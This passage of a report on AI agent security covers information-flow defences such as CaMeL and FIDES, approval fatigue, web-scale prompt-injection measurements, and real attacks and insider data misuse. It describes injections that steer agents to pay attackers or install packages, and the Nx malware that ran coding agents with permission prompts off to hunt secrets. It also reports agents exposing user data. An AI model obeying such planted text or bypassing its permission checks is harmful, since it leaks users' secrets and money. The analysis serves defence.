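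The guarantees can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave an orchestrator, a database agent and a messaging agent a CaMeL harness each, and asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database passed safely through two agents as untrusted data. The orchestrator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider as well. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. It stopped every attack in their tests.

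CaMeL needs even more adjustment for an agent that works by looking at a screen, because its planner can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write in advance what to do in every situation it could foresee. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for CaMeL's plans in an earlier benchmark, and about half the steps never ran. A planted instruction can't add a step to such a plan, but an attacker can use false content to influence which of the existing steps run. When the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, the agent followed its plan for closing cookie notices and clicked through to the attacker's site.

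### How many tasks the agent can still do

Researchers mostly measure how much these limits reduce an agent's ability to complete tasks with AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent does 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. Other runs include planted text meant to divert the agent. Costa and colleagues tested three agents running on GPT-4o. The first four columns show the share of tasks completed without an attack.

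| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Labels and rules only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

With FIDES, average completion across the four settings fell from 84% to 50%. Many of the lost tasks are ones the rules are supposed to block, such as several banking tasks that ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. Others failed because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or made wrong or unnecessary tool calls. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

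Studies of CaMeL disagree about how much it reduces task completion. Tests by He and colleagues found that it stopped every attack, lowered completion by about 20% and used five times as many tokens. *SecureClaw* (2026) also reports no successful attacks, in 629 tests, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Differences in setup probably explain much of the difference in completion. CaMeL's planner writes its program before it sees any data, so it needs a description of what each tool will return, and AgentDojo doesn't supply one. The *SecureClaw* tests also used an adapted version of CaMeL's code.

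The drop in task completion seems to shrink as models improve. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion for those two by less than one additional point.

AgentDojo may overstate how well these designs work. By Li and colleagues' count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, such as a purchase in which the shop emails a one-time code at the checkout. The three commercial models they focused on completed 52% to 60% of these tasks without defences and none with CaMeL. The models were old (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), but a better planner can't entirely fix this, because the next step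 may depend on an email that hasn't been sent yet. In a clinic, sending out appointment reminders follows a fixed plan, but sorting out a refused insurance claim usually doesn't.

Another successor, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), checks the planner's program before any tool runs, which saves the effort of running plans that would fail. An operator can state a rule about the whole task, for example that no record leaves before a doctor has approved it. Software called a model checker then explores every path the program could take. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns it as an example and the planner tries to repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

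### Asking the user, and approval fatigue

All these designs ask a person to decide when the rules can't settle a case. People who see many requests for approval tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval or confirmation fatigue. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while tired from jet lag.

There is little evidence about approval fatigue with AI agents in particular. Kolluri and colleagues describe the problem and cite studies from 2011 and 2016, but they didn't measure it. Their experiments assume that a person approves every legitimate request and stops every malicious one, which a fatigued person may not do.

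They did measure how often an agent has to ask. Many commercial agents ask before every action with consequences. An agent with labels needs to ask only when an action breaks a rule. These are the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, where Prudentia is the researchers' improved version of FIDES:

| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
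| Asks before every action with consequences | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and rules only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

When someone was there to give approvals, the agents with labels completed about as many tasks as the agent without them, and asked for approval less often. When nobody was there, they completed far more tasks than it did. Brook Street's agent works through the night, so the last column may matter most to the practice.

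Prudentia does better partly because its planner can see the rules and plan around them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, Adler can vouch for the email once and let the agent do all ten. This is risky because vouching makes everything in the email trusted, including white text that Adler can't see. The harness would have to show her exactly what the planner will read. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such a screen to future work.

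An approval also has to apply only to the message the user approved. Dongol analyses an agent that needs its user's permission for each message it sends. Say Adler approves a reply to Tom Keane. Before the agent sends it, a planted email makes the model try to send private data to a stranger. If the harness recorded only that Adler had approved one message, it allows the message to the stranger. It then blocks the reply to Keane, because the approval has already been used. The harness can prevent this by tying each approval to the exact recipient and text that Adler saw, and asking her again if either changes.

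## Weakness, attempt and theft: what has happened outside the laboratory

The limits Brook Street puts on its agent slow its work and leave some tasks unfinished, so the practice would want to know how often people attack agents like its own. News stories are a poor guide because they often fail to distinguish between weaknesses, attempts and confirmed losses.

A weakness is a way to make a system misbehave that someone, usually a security researcher, has shown to work. An attempt is an attack that a real adversary has aimed at other people's systems, whether or not it worked. A confirmed loss is data, money or control that an identifiable victim has lost, with evidence tying the loss to the attack.

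If a researcher buys the same agent, fills a test mailbox with invented patients and gets the agent to forward a record, that shows a weakness. The evidence is a demonstration that others can repeat on the same version of the product. If a stranger sends Brook Street an email with hidden instructions to forward the patient list, that is an attempt. The email is most of the evidence, but investigators also need some reason to think its author meant harm, since researchers and pranksters plant hidden instructions too. If the mail server's log shows that the agent then sent Tom Keane's record to the stranger, the practice has a confirmed loss. Without the log, the practice would have to find the record in the wrong hands and rule out other causes, such as a stolen password.

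EchoLeak and ZombieAgent were weaknesses, because researchers built the attacks and reported them. Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) describes another. The reporter gave OpenClaw a throwaway mailbox and some fake files. An email from an unknown address asked for bank details, and the agent, running a small Qwen model, found an invented bank statement and sent it back, so nobody lost anything.

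*Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) presents attempted attacks as evidence of actual losses. Freestone, an executive at a data-security company, wrote that attackers were hijacking AI systems in real use, resulting in stolen data and credentials, and cited reports that Google and Forcepoint had published the week before. Both companies had found planted instructions on web pages, but neither described an agent that had obeyed them.

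### Instructions planted on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for planted instructions at 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of what the public archive Common Crawl collected in October 2025. They searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, added pages from two search engines that scan internet-connected servers, and reviewed the matches. About half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. That left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

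In the archive alone, 9,676 pages contained an injection, or about eight in every million. The true share is probably higher. The search could miss injections with unusual wording or in other languages, and the archive contains little from sites that require a login and no text that sites show only to AI agents.

Most of the injections had nothing to do with theft. Some had more than one purpose, so the figures add up to more than the total:

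| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Expose bots, for example in job applications | 3,096 |
| Replace the system's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, a source or a person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or the system's own instructions | 13 |

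Thirteen of the injections, fewer than one in a thousand, were meant to obtain information, and nine of those targeted only the system's own instructions. Site operators had placed 78% of the injections on their own sites. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but an operator who tells AI scrapers to write nonsense may just want to keep them away. Only 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. The most common, which occurs 3,504 times, is an instruction to return random numbers.

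To test whether models obey such text, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections. They supplied each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. When they stripped the pages down to plain text, the models followed the injection 3.9% of the time overall, and small models 8%. Formats that kept the page's structure lowered the rate to 0.2–1.1%, perhaps because a model could then detect that the text was hidden.

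The 0.2% is less reassuring than it looks, since the model failed to produce a usable answer in 25.8% of those runs. They used the server's raw response, the longest format, and most of the failures happened because the page was too long. A simplified snapshot of the page is a fairer test. The models failed on only 3.5% of the snapshots and obeyed the injection on 1.1%, so structure probably does help. But none of the models had tools, and obeying usually meant something like answering in German, so the rates don't show how often a page could make an agent send data or money.

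Google searched monthly editions of the same archive for its April 2026 report and found a small number of injections that aimed to steal data, which were cruder than the rest. The example it published looked like an experiment by the site's author, and Google saw little use of the more advanced exfiltration prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Google did report the 32% rise in malicious cases, but not the number of cases, so the increase could be from a very low base.

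Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by Forcepoint, examines ten pages one by one. The PayPal page, which asked for $5,000, looks like attempted fraud. Others look much less serious. One tells an AI tool that copyright law forbids it to answer and that it should write a poem about corn. Another asks for an API key but also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking contest, so it may be a puzzle.

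Sewani concludes that every case ends with a real-world action, but the evidence is the planted text, which does not show any agent carrying out the action. Forcepoint also takes the same wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling. The larger count makes copying seem at least as likely, since a few templates account for nearly everything it found and most of them belong to site operators.

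### Attempts by criminals

A website that the security company Zscaler reported in July 2026 is clearer evidence of criminal intent. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the site pretended to offer a software library. Human visitors saw a demand for a fee, and off-screen text contained instructions for AI agents on how to pay it in cryptocurrency. The fee was 0.0012 ether, a few dollars. Zscaler suspects that the attacker kept it low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit.

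Ether payments go on a public ledger, so Zscaler could check the attacker's wallet. The wallet had received money, but never that amount, so this is an attempt with no proven loss. When Zscaler tested the site on its own agent, four of 26 models paid.

In October 2026 another company, Forever Security, described an attempt on one of its customers. Coding agents look for a project's rules in a file called AGENTS.md, and a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval, as Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains. Somebody had planted such a file, disguised as dull engineering guidelines, to get OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package, which Forever's software blocked.

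Forever then tested the file, mostly with a harmless substitute for the package. Codex ran it in more than 90% of tries, though only when the user had already worked in that folder. Claude Code followed a different file, which the researchers had written, about half the time. The file on the customer's computer is evidence that someone attempted an attack, and the test results show how vulnerable the agents were.

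Criminals have also begun to sell tools for this. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes kits, sold on closed forums from about $150 a month, that hide instructions in emails, PDF files, web pages and calendar invitations. Invitations are useful to attackers because a calendar may add them automatically, and an assistant may then summarise them before the user has accepted. Proofpoint called the methods experimental and doubted that an agent would act on one of the PDF instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) points out that Proofpoint had not established widespread criminal use of the attacks.

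Discussion on criminal forums is weaker evidence, because people discuss many things they never do. The security company Bitsight followed 16 of these forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools, rose by 67%. Jailbreaking was still the most discussed AI topic there, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026).

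Malicious add-ons are easier to count because attackers have to publish them. The security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to more than 3,000 during the first half of 2026. OpenClaw also uses skills, but ESET counted skills for agents in general, so its figures don't show how many malicious skills were meant for OpenClaw or how many people installed one.

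Some add-ons for AI agents are ordinary malware. In a campaign called FakeGit, attackers passed off more than 800 fake code repositories as agent skills or MCP connectors. Someone who installs one can have their passwords stolen even if no model follows a planted instruction.

### Confirmed losses

In August 2025, attackers copied data from hundreds of companies through Drift, a chat agent that the software company Salesloft supplies for its customers' websites. Drift held access tokens to read and update those customers' records in Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support data. The attackers obtained the tokens and used them to query Salesforce directly. Salesforce accepted the requests because the tokens were genuine. Google's security researchers reported that the attackers then searched the copied data for passwords and keys to other systems.

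The attackers did not have to trick a model or interact with the agent, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. The short-lived credentials that NIST recommends might have prevented the theft.

The Nx attack, in the same month, did use agents. Nx is a set of tools for programmers, and the attackers stole a credential that let them publish malicious versions of it. @IT's *「エラーログをAIに解析させる」だけで感染 社内のAIを乗っ取る攻撃、対策は？*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, describes what happened next:

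1. When a programmer installed the package, a script checked the computer for Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q, three coding agents.
2. If the script found one, it started the agent with permission requests switched off and told it to look for cryptocurrency wallets, API keys and other secrets.
3. The results went to public GitHub repositories that the attackers had created.

The attack exposed thousands of secrets belonging to hundreds of organisations. The attackers hijacked agents, but they already had a program running on each computer that could have searched the files without one. According to Kaspersky, using the agent saved them from writing special tools and made the search harder to spot, since coding agents routinely read configuration files. It also made the attack less reliable, because agents sometimes refused on ethical grounds and the attackers had to make the script wait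 for slow ones. The published totals don't separate what the agents found from what the rest of the malware collected.

A coding assistant sent live passwords to an outside AI service with no attacker involved, according to reporting from November 2026. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *'I leaked secrets'* that the assistant exposed access tokens for a personnel system. This was a confirmed disclosure but not a theft, because nobody set out to take the passwords. The company would still be wise to replace them all, as it would after a theft. A filter for planted instructions would not have stopped the leak, because there were none, but the harness could have prevented it by giving the assistant one token instead of the whole file.

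Some real losses involve an agent that nobody hijacked. In September 2026 Spain's data protection agency publicised its first notification of a breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent. According to The Straits Times' *Spanish data watchdog publicises first AI agent-linked data breach report*, the agent logged in to an organisation's system, found a flaw, altered personal data and viewed invoices. The agent was the attacker's own tool. A victim's report to a regulator is good evidence of a loss, although the agency was still reviewing this one.

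In other cases, attackers use a supposed agent only as bait. Help Net Security's *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (2026) describes how people who downloaded a supposed cryptocurrency trading agent in 2026 got a program that replaced their browser wallet with a copy and stole the password.

None of these losses began with text planted in an email or on a web page, the attack examined in most of the laboratory research. Few such attacks have been confirmed as successful so far, according to @IT.

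### Why known thefts are rarer than known weaknesses

Four explanations are plausible: few criminals are trying, defences stop most of those who do, victims don't notice, or victims notice and keep quiet. A simple formula shows how they combine. Let $A$ be the number of attempts, $s$ the share that succeed, $d$ the share of successful thefts that somebody detects, and $r$ the share of detected thefts that become public. The number of publicly known thefts is then

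$$K = A \cdot s \cdot d \cdot r.$$

The number of publicly known thefts isn't enough to work out how many thefts or attempts there have been. If attackers made 100,000 attempts and 5% succeeded, there would be 5,000 thefts. If one in ten of those were detected, and one in ten of the detected thefts were made public, the public would know of 50. The public would also know of 50 if there had been only 1,000 attempts with the same success rate, and every theft had been detected and made public.

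There is decent evidence that few criminals are trying to steal data this way. The web measurement found only 13 attempts to obtain information, and Proofpoint thinks criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. Google similarly suggests that attackers had less reason to try because injection was difficult and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out their orders reliably, but it expects both to change. The main gap in this evidence is that archives of the public web don't contain emails, which is how an attacker would try to get into Adler's mailbox.

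Working defences explain part of the difference for office assistants, whose makers have usually fixed reported weaknesses before the details became public. Defences explain much less of it for coding agents, because two experiments tested those agents in real companies.

In the first experiment, called AgentJacking, researchers sent fake error messages to companies that use Sentry, a service that records software faults. The messages contained an instruction to run a package, and agents at more than 100 companies did so when they read the error logs. The package only contacted the researchers' server. Sentry blocked one pattern of message but decided against a full fix.

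TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found 120 websites whose instructions for AI tools pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names themselves and supplied packages that reported back when someone installed them. A Fortune 500 company's system installed one within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The experiment is harder to classify than a laboratory test because the agents and companies were real, but it still shows only a weakness, since no adversary took part and nobody stole anything. It makes it hard to believe that defences alone are keeping coding agents safe.

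Detection is also probably poor. Kaspersky observes that security software looks for malicious files and suspicious behaviour, while a hijacked coding agent does what it normally does, with its user's permissions. The malicious package that Forever blocked belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. The known cases may also be the ones that were easiest to notice. The Nx attackers put the stolen data on public pages, where anyone could find it, but an attack like ShadowLeak could have left no sign that a small business would notice.

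Non-disclosure is the hardest to assess because the evidence is missing. European law requires organisations to report many personal data breaches to a regulator, but a stolen API key may not count as personal data, and the reports need not become public. Spain's agency did not name the victim or the model.

Each explanation predicts something that researchers, companies or regulators could check:

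| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Few criminals are trying (low $A$) | Decoy agents with invented mailboxes, left open to the public for months, receive few attacks |
| Defences work (low $s$) | Harmless tests on agents in real companies fail, and fail more often each year |
| Victims don't notice (low $d$) | AI companies search their old logs for a newly discovered attack and find thefts that no customer had reported |
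| Victims keep quiet (low $r$) | Confidential reports to insurers and regulators greatly outnumber public cases |

Attacks on coding agents probably succeed fairly often, come from a modest but growing number of attackers, and are detected only some of the time. For assistants that read email, nobody outside the companies that run them has enough evidence to tell whether attempts are rare or go unnoticed. OpenAI and Microsoft could search their logs for the period before each fix. Microsoft's statement that it knew of no attacks using EchoLeak would be more informative if it described such a search.

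Brook Street could run its own small test by adding an invented patient to its records, with an email address that appears nowhere else. If a message arrived at that address, the practice would know that someone had copied the record, but not whether a stranger had hijacked the agent or the office manager had sold the list.

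## Misuse by people with legitimate access

Brook Street's office manager could have sold the patient list without hijacking the agent, because an administrator's ordinary login gives access to the agent's logs and shows which accounts it uses.

Insider misuse is the use of authorised access for an unauthorised purpose. Access is authorised if the organisation gave the person an account with access to the data. Whether the purpose is authorised depends on what the job requires, what the organisation's rules and contracts allow, and how people could expect their information to be used when they shared it. For example, a clinician may open a patient's record to treat him. Opening it to find out how his divorce is going is misuse, even though she uses the same login and sees the same page.

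This is why defenses against outsiders don't stop insiders. The manager passes the password check, and there are no planted instructions for a detector to find. Information-flow control comes closer, but the manager is a permitted reader and the labels don't cover the reason for reading. Blocking outbound traffic doesn't stop the manager from copying a few names from the screen onto paper. The harness could require a reason before it opens a record, but a dishonest person can type a false one.

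### Snooping, reuse, compelled disclosure and carelessness

People use "misuse of data" for four different events, which differ mainly in who made the decision.

| Event | Who decides | Example at Brook Street |
|---|---|---|
| Snooping or theft | One employee or contractor | The office manager sells the patient list |
| Reuse by the company | The company's management | The AI company trains a model on Adler's drafts |
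| Compelled disclosure | A court, or police with legal powers | A judge in Keane's custody case orders the practice to hand over the agent's logs |
| Careless exposure | Nobody | The seller of the scheduling add-on leaves its transcripts open to the internet |

Snooping is the clearest case of insider misuse because the employee breaks the employer's own rules. A company that reuses data for training or advertising wrote those rules itself, so it has to be judged by what it told users and what the law allows.

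Courts can also make a company keep more data. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete. Willison notes that the order extended to temporary chats and to output for paying API customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. The order did not itself give anyone the chats, but a court can still demand preserved chats, and a dishonest employee can still steal them.

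Careless exposure is common at companies that run AI products. Maiberg (2026), in *Millions of peoples' privacy rights reportedly compromised in AI apps data breach*, reported that the app Chat & Ask AI had exposed hundreds of millions of users' private messages. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Claude conversations had turned up in Google searches because the "share" button created a web address that search engines could find. The same weakness had earlier exposed almost 100,000 ChatGPT conversations.

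Agents can also expose user data themselves. OpenAI found 53 cases in which its own agents had mistakenly uploaded ChatGPT users' images to outside hosting services, according to *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei*, a Romanian news report by Mediafax. The images came from users who had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI had already separated the images from the users' accounts.

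A careless exposure can also give more employees access to sensitive data. Down (2026) reported in *Meta AI agent's instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees* that in March 2026 an engineer at Meta followed an AI agent's instructions and exposed a large amount of user and company data to other employees. Any of them who then browsed the data out of curiosity would have been snooping, even though they gained access by mistake.

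### Who can see an agent's data

Operators largely set their own access controls. OpenAI tells business customers that they control who has access within their organisation and which internal sources are connected. At Brook Street, the office manager chooses these settings and is also one of the people the settings should restrict.

Agents also copy data into places people don't think of. When a programmer gives Codex a task from the workplace chat service Slack, OpenAI stores the request's messages and relevant context with the task, according to Slack's *OpenAI Codex*. A colleague's remark in that conversation can therefore end up in a second record that the colleague may not know exists.

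A developer's rules depend on the product. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rules for consumer chats. The business rows below come from a guide by Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, so they are less authoritative than a contract.

| Data | Who may read it | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer accounts | A limited number of authorised staff and outside service providers | Reasons include investigating abuse or a security incident |
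| Claude, consumer accounts | Designated safety staff, or staff handling feedback | Enforcing the usage policy, or the user's consent when sending feedback |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Authorised staff | Resolving incidents, recovering conversations with permission, legal duties |
| OpenAI's API and ChatGPT Team | Staff and, in some cases, outside contractors | Engineering support, possible abuse, legal duties |

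OpenAI also sends selected portions of consumer content to outside companies for annotation, in which people label or grade examples used to train a model. According to an OpenAI document quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, outside support providers also process customer data, but only what the customer chooses to share in a support case. If Brook Street's manager pastes a patient's email into a support request to show what went wrong, a support worker can read it.

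These documents are the best public evidence of who is allowed to look at user data, but they are promises and don't show who actually looks or how often. For example, "a limited number" of people could mean twenty or two thousand.

They can also mislead someone in Keane's position. OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) doesn't apply to content that the company processes for business customers. Those customers' agreements with OpenAI govern that content instead. The agent handles Keane's emails, but he never signed Brook Street's agreement and probably can't read it.

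### Testing the definition

A safety reviewer who reads a chat that software has flagged as a possible threat has authorised access and an authorised purpose, even if the user objects. CIO Insider reports that OpenAI's trained moderators may review messages that suggest a danger to other people and refer them to the police. No court has compelled this kind of disclosure, so the company is responsible for the decision. The reviewer may need to read the user's earlier chats to judge whether the threat is serious, but reading the same chats out of curiosity about the user's love life would be misuse.

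Whether an engineer may open a real transcript to fix a bug is harder to judge, because it depends on the company's wording. An earlier Anthropic privacy policy listed debugging among its purposes for using personal data. Anthropic's help page on consumer chats bars staff access except for feedback and policy enforcement, which don't cover an engineer looking for an ordinary fault. OpenAI, by contrast, accepts engineering support as a reason for staff to access API data.

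An engineer who is allowed to read user conversations for debugging can still read too many. One who opens forty real conversations when three invented ones would have reproduced the fault is better described as careless than as misusing data. If one of the forty mentions a coming merger and the engineer buys shares, that is misuse, because the engineer had permission to read the conversation only for debugging.

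In the last case, a contractor who is grading conversations recognises a neighbour in one of them. The contractor has done nothing wrong, since the company supplied the chat without the contractor knowing whose it was. But the neighbour agreed, at most, to a stranger reading it. In terms of contextual integrity, the recipient has changed from an anonymous reviewer to someone who knows the neighbour. The contractor should stop reading and pass the chat to someone else. Telling a mutual friend about it would clearly be misuse. Finishing the review and telling no one falls between the two, because the purpose is still authorised. The contractor's access would look the same in the logs as any other contractor's. The company can prevent most such cases by removing names and faces before review, which Meta did not always do in the cases below.

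### Ring and Twitter

The best-documented cases come from companies that held users' data before AI agents existed. In May 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the home-camera company Ring of failing to restrict employees' and contractors' access to customers' videos. Over several months, one employee had watched thousands of recordings from cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring stopped the employee only after a colleague noticed.

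The recordings belonged to at least 81 women, some of them Ring employees. The employee found intimate videos by picking out cameras that customers had given names such as "Master Bedroom". The complaint, which Good Morning America quotes, describes "dangerously overbroad access". Before July 2017, Ring had no technical or procedural limits on employees' ability to download, save or transfer videos.

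The same complaint accused Ring of training algorithms on customers' videos without consent and of security failures that let hackers take over cameras. One poorly protected store of data can be abused in several ways. Ring settled, and the FTC sent customers 117,044 payments averaging about $48, for a total of more than $5.6 million.

In 2019, prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with collecting information about users for Saudi Arabia, a case driven by money and politics rather than curiosity. The San Francisco Examiner's *Two former Twitter employees, Saudi businessman accused of spying for Saudi Arabia* reports that Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, allegedly accessed more than 6,000 accounts between May and November 2015. The data included email addresses, phone numbers, birth dates and internet addresses, which could help a government identify and locate its critics. Twitter officials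 confronted Alzabarah that December, and he left for Saudi Arabia the next day.

The other employee, Ahmad Abouammo, managed partnerships with media figures in the Middle East. A jury convicted him in August 2022, according to the Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty*, and a court later sentenced him to 42 months in prison, according to the department's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. Prosecutors said that after he left the company for another job in May 2015, he passed the Saudi government's requests to former colleagues. Data can therefore still leak through a former employee's colleagues after an organisation removes that person's login.

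Neither man's job at Twitter required access to users' private information, according to the complaint as summarised in Fox News' *2 Twitter employees recruited by Saudi Arabia to find critics' personal info*. Prosecutors therefore called Alzabarah's access unauthorised, though he was an employee and could view the data through Twitter's systems. This report counts his conduct as insider misuse because he relied on access that came with his job. From December 2015 Twitter restricted user information to staff whose duties required it, so an engineer who tried the same thing afterwards would have had to get past a control, as an outsider would.

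### Meta's contractors

People who review AI conversations and recordings often work for outside companies. In August 2025, four contract workers told Business Insider that users of Meta's chatbot shared their real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). Meta had hired the workers through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier to review chats and improve its AI. Two workers also saw selfies, according to *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025).

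In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published a more serious account from workers at Sama, a Kenyan outsourcing company that labelled data for Meta. The workers described footage from Meta's camera-equipped Ray-Ban glasses that showed people undressing, using the bathroom and having sex. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that reviewers had also seen credit card numbers, and that a pair of glasses left on a bedside table had filmed the wearer's partner without consent.

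Meta replied that it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with Meta AI, as its privacy policy states, and that it filters the data first. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see* reports that nobody had anonymised the footage and that workers could see faces and documents. Both accounts could be true if the filter missed a lot, but it would then have failed to protect the people whose faces were visible.

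These reports describe workers reviewing material that Meta's contractors assigned to them. They are evidence of wide human access and of a dispute about consent, but none shows a reviewer snooping. That access still matters for insider misuse, because a worker who can see a name, a face and a credit card number has the information a thief would need. The Ring employee also started with only ordinary access.

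The workers who spoke out are a difficult case for the definition too. Meta did not give them access to the footage so that they could describe it to journalists. But they described it in general terms to expose how Meta treated the people in it, and it would be perverse to count that as misuse of those people's data, so an employer's rules can't be the only test of purpose. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). By September a lawsuit over the glasses had added bystanders, people who were recorded by the glasses but did not own a pair.

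### Few known cases at AI developers

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no well-documented public case of an employee at a leading AI developer snooping on users' conversations for personal reasons. The reported insider incidents at these developers concern company secrets.

The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 after staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. The engineer had no authority to attend meetings there, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors have charged the engineer, but no court has convicted anyone. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed customer data, according to the Associated Press' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).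 Researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, that AI companies need tighter limits on what employees can access.

The investigation itself may have involved OpenAI reading a user's chats. The complaint cites queries from a chatbot account about building and encrypting an audio recorder, and Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* reports that the account belonged to the engineer's spouse. Nobody has named the chatbot. A security adviser quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee* says that if it was OpenAI's, the company could easily have read the stored chats. This would probably be authorised, since investigating a security incident is one of OpenAI's stated reasons for access, but it would mean that the victim of a crime had searched its customers' conversations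 to solve it.

OpenAI also fired three safety researchers that October for breaking rules on "handling sensitive information". The researchers dispute the reason and say the company put its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Neither side has suggested that users' data was involved.

Another dispute is about drafts of unpublished research that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had put into Codex. When OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, Buckmaster asked whether the model had seen the drafts, and stressed that this was not an accusation. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) denies that anyone accessed specific user data. It first allowed that anonymised data from the two mathematicians' use of OpenAI's products might have helped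 to improve its models. A day later, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI said it was impossible for Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months to have had any influence. Those two months include the breakthrough in August, but the project had lasted almost a year. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, especially as the proofs differ, but the evidence is in OpenAI's own records, which Buckmaster can't check.

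The same difficulty would hide a snooping employee. The user sees no strange login and loses no file, because a person who reads a chat leaves it unchanged. The company may have a record of the access, but most of the entries will be legitimate. Suppose Brook Street's staff open 300 records on each of 22 working days a month, and one opening is snooping. If an alarm catches that one but also goes off for 1% of the legitimate openings, the practice has to investigate

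$$0.01 \times (300 \times 22 - 1) \approx 66$$

innocent openings to find the guilty one. A large AI developer has far more records, and its safety reviewers read strangers' disturbing chats as part of the job, so unusual reading is normal there.

A company that catches someone snooping has little reason to announce it. Ring's practices before July 2017 appeared in an FTC complaint almost six years later. But AI developers may have better controls than Ring did, and Anthropic's default of no staff access would prevent much casual snooping if it works as described. The lack of public cases could reflect either companies not disclosing them or better controls, so it is weak evidence that snooping is rare.

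### What agents add

A snooper at Ring could see videos and one at Twitter could see contact details, but an agent's logs combine material from every account it uses. The logs at Brook Street would hold Adler's mail, her calendar, extracts from patient records and the questions she asked about them. Much of this belongs to people who never used the agent. Before the practice bought the agent, the office manager might have needed three logins to collect the same information, and might not have been able to get all of them.

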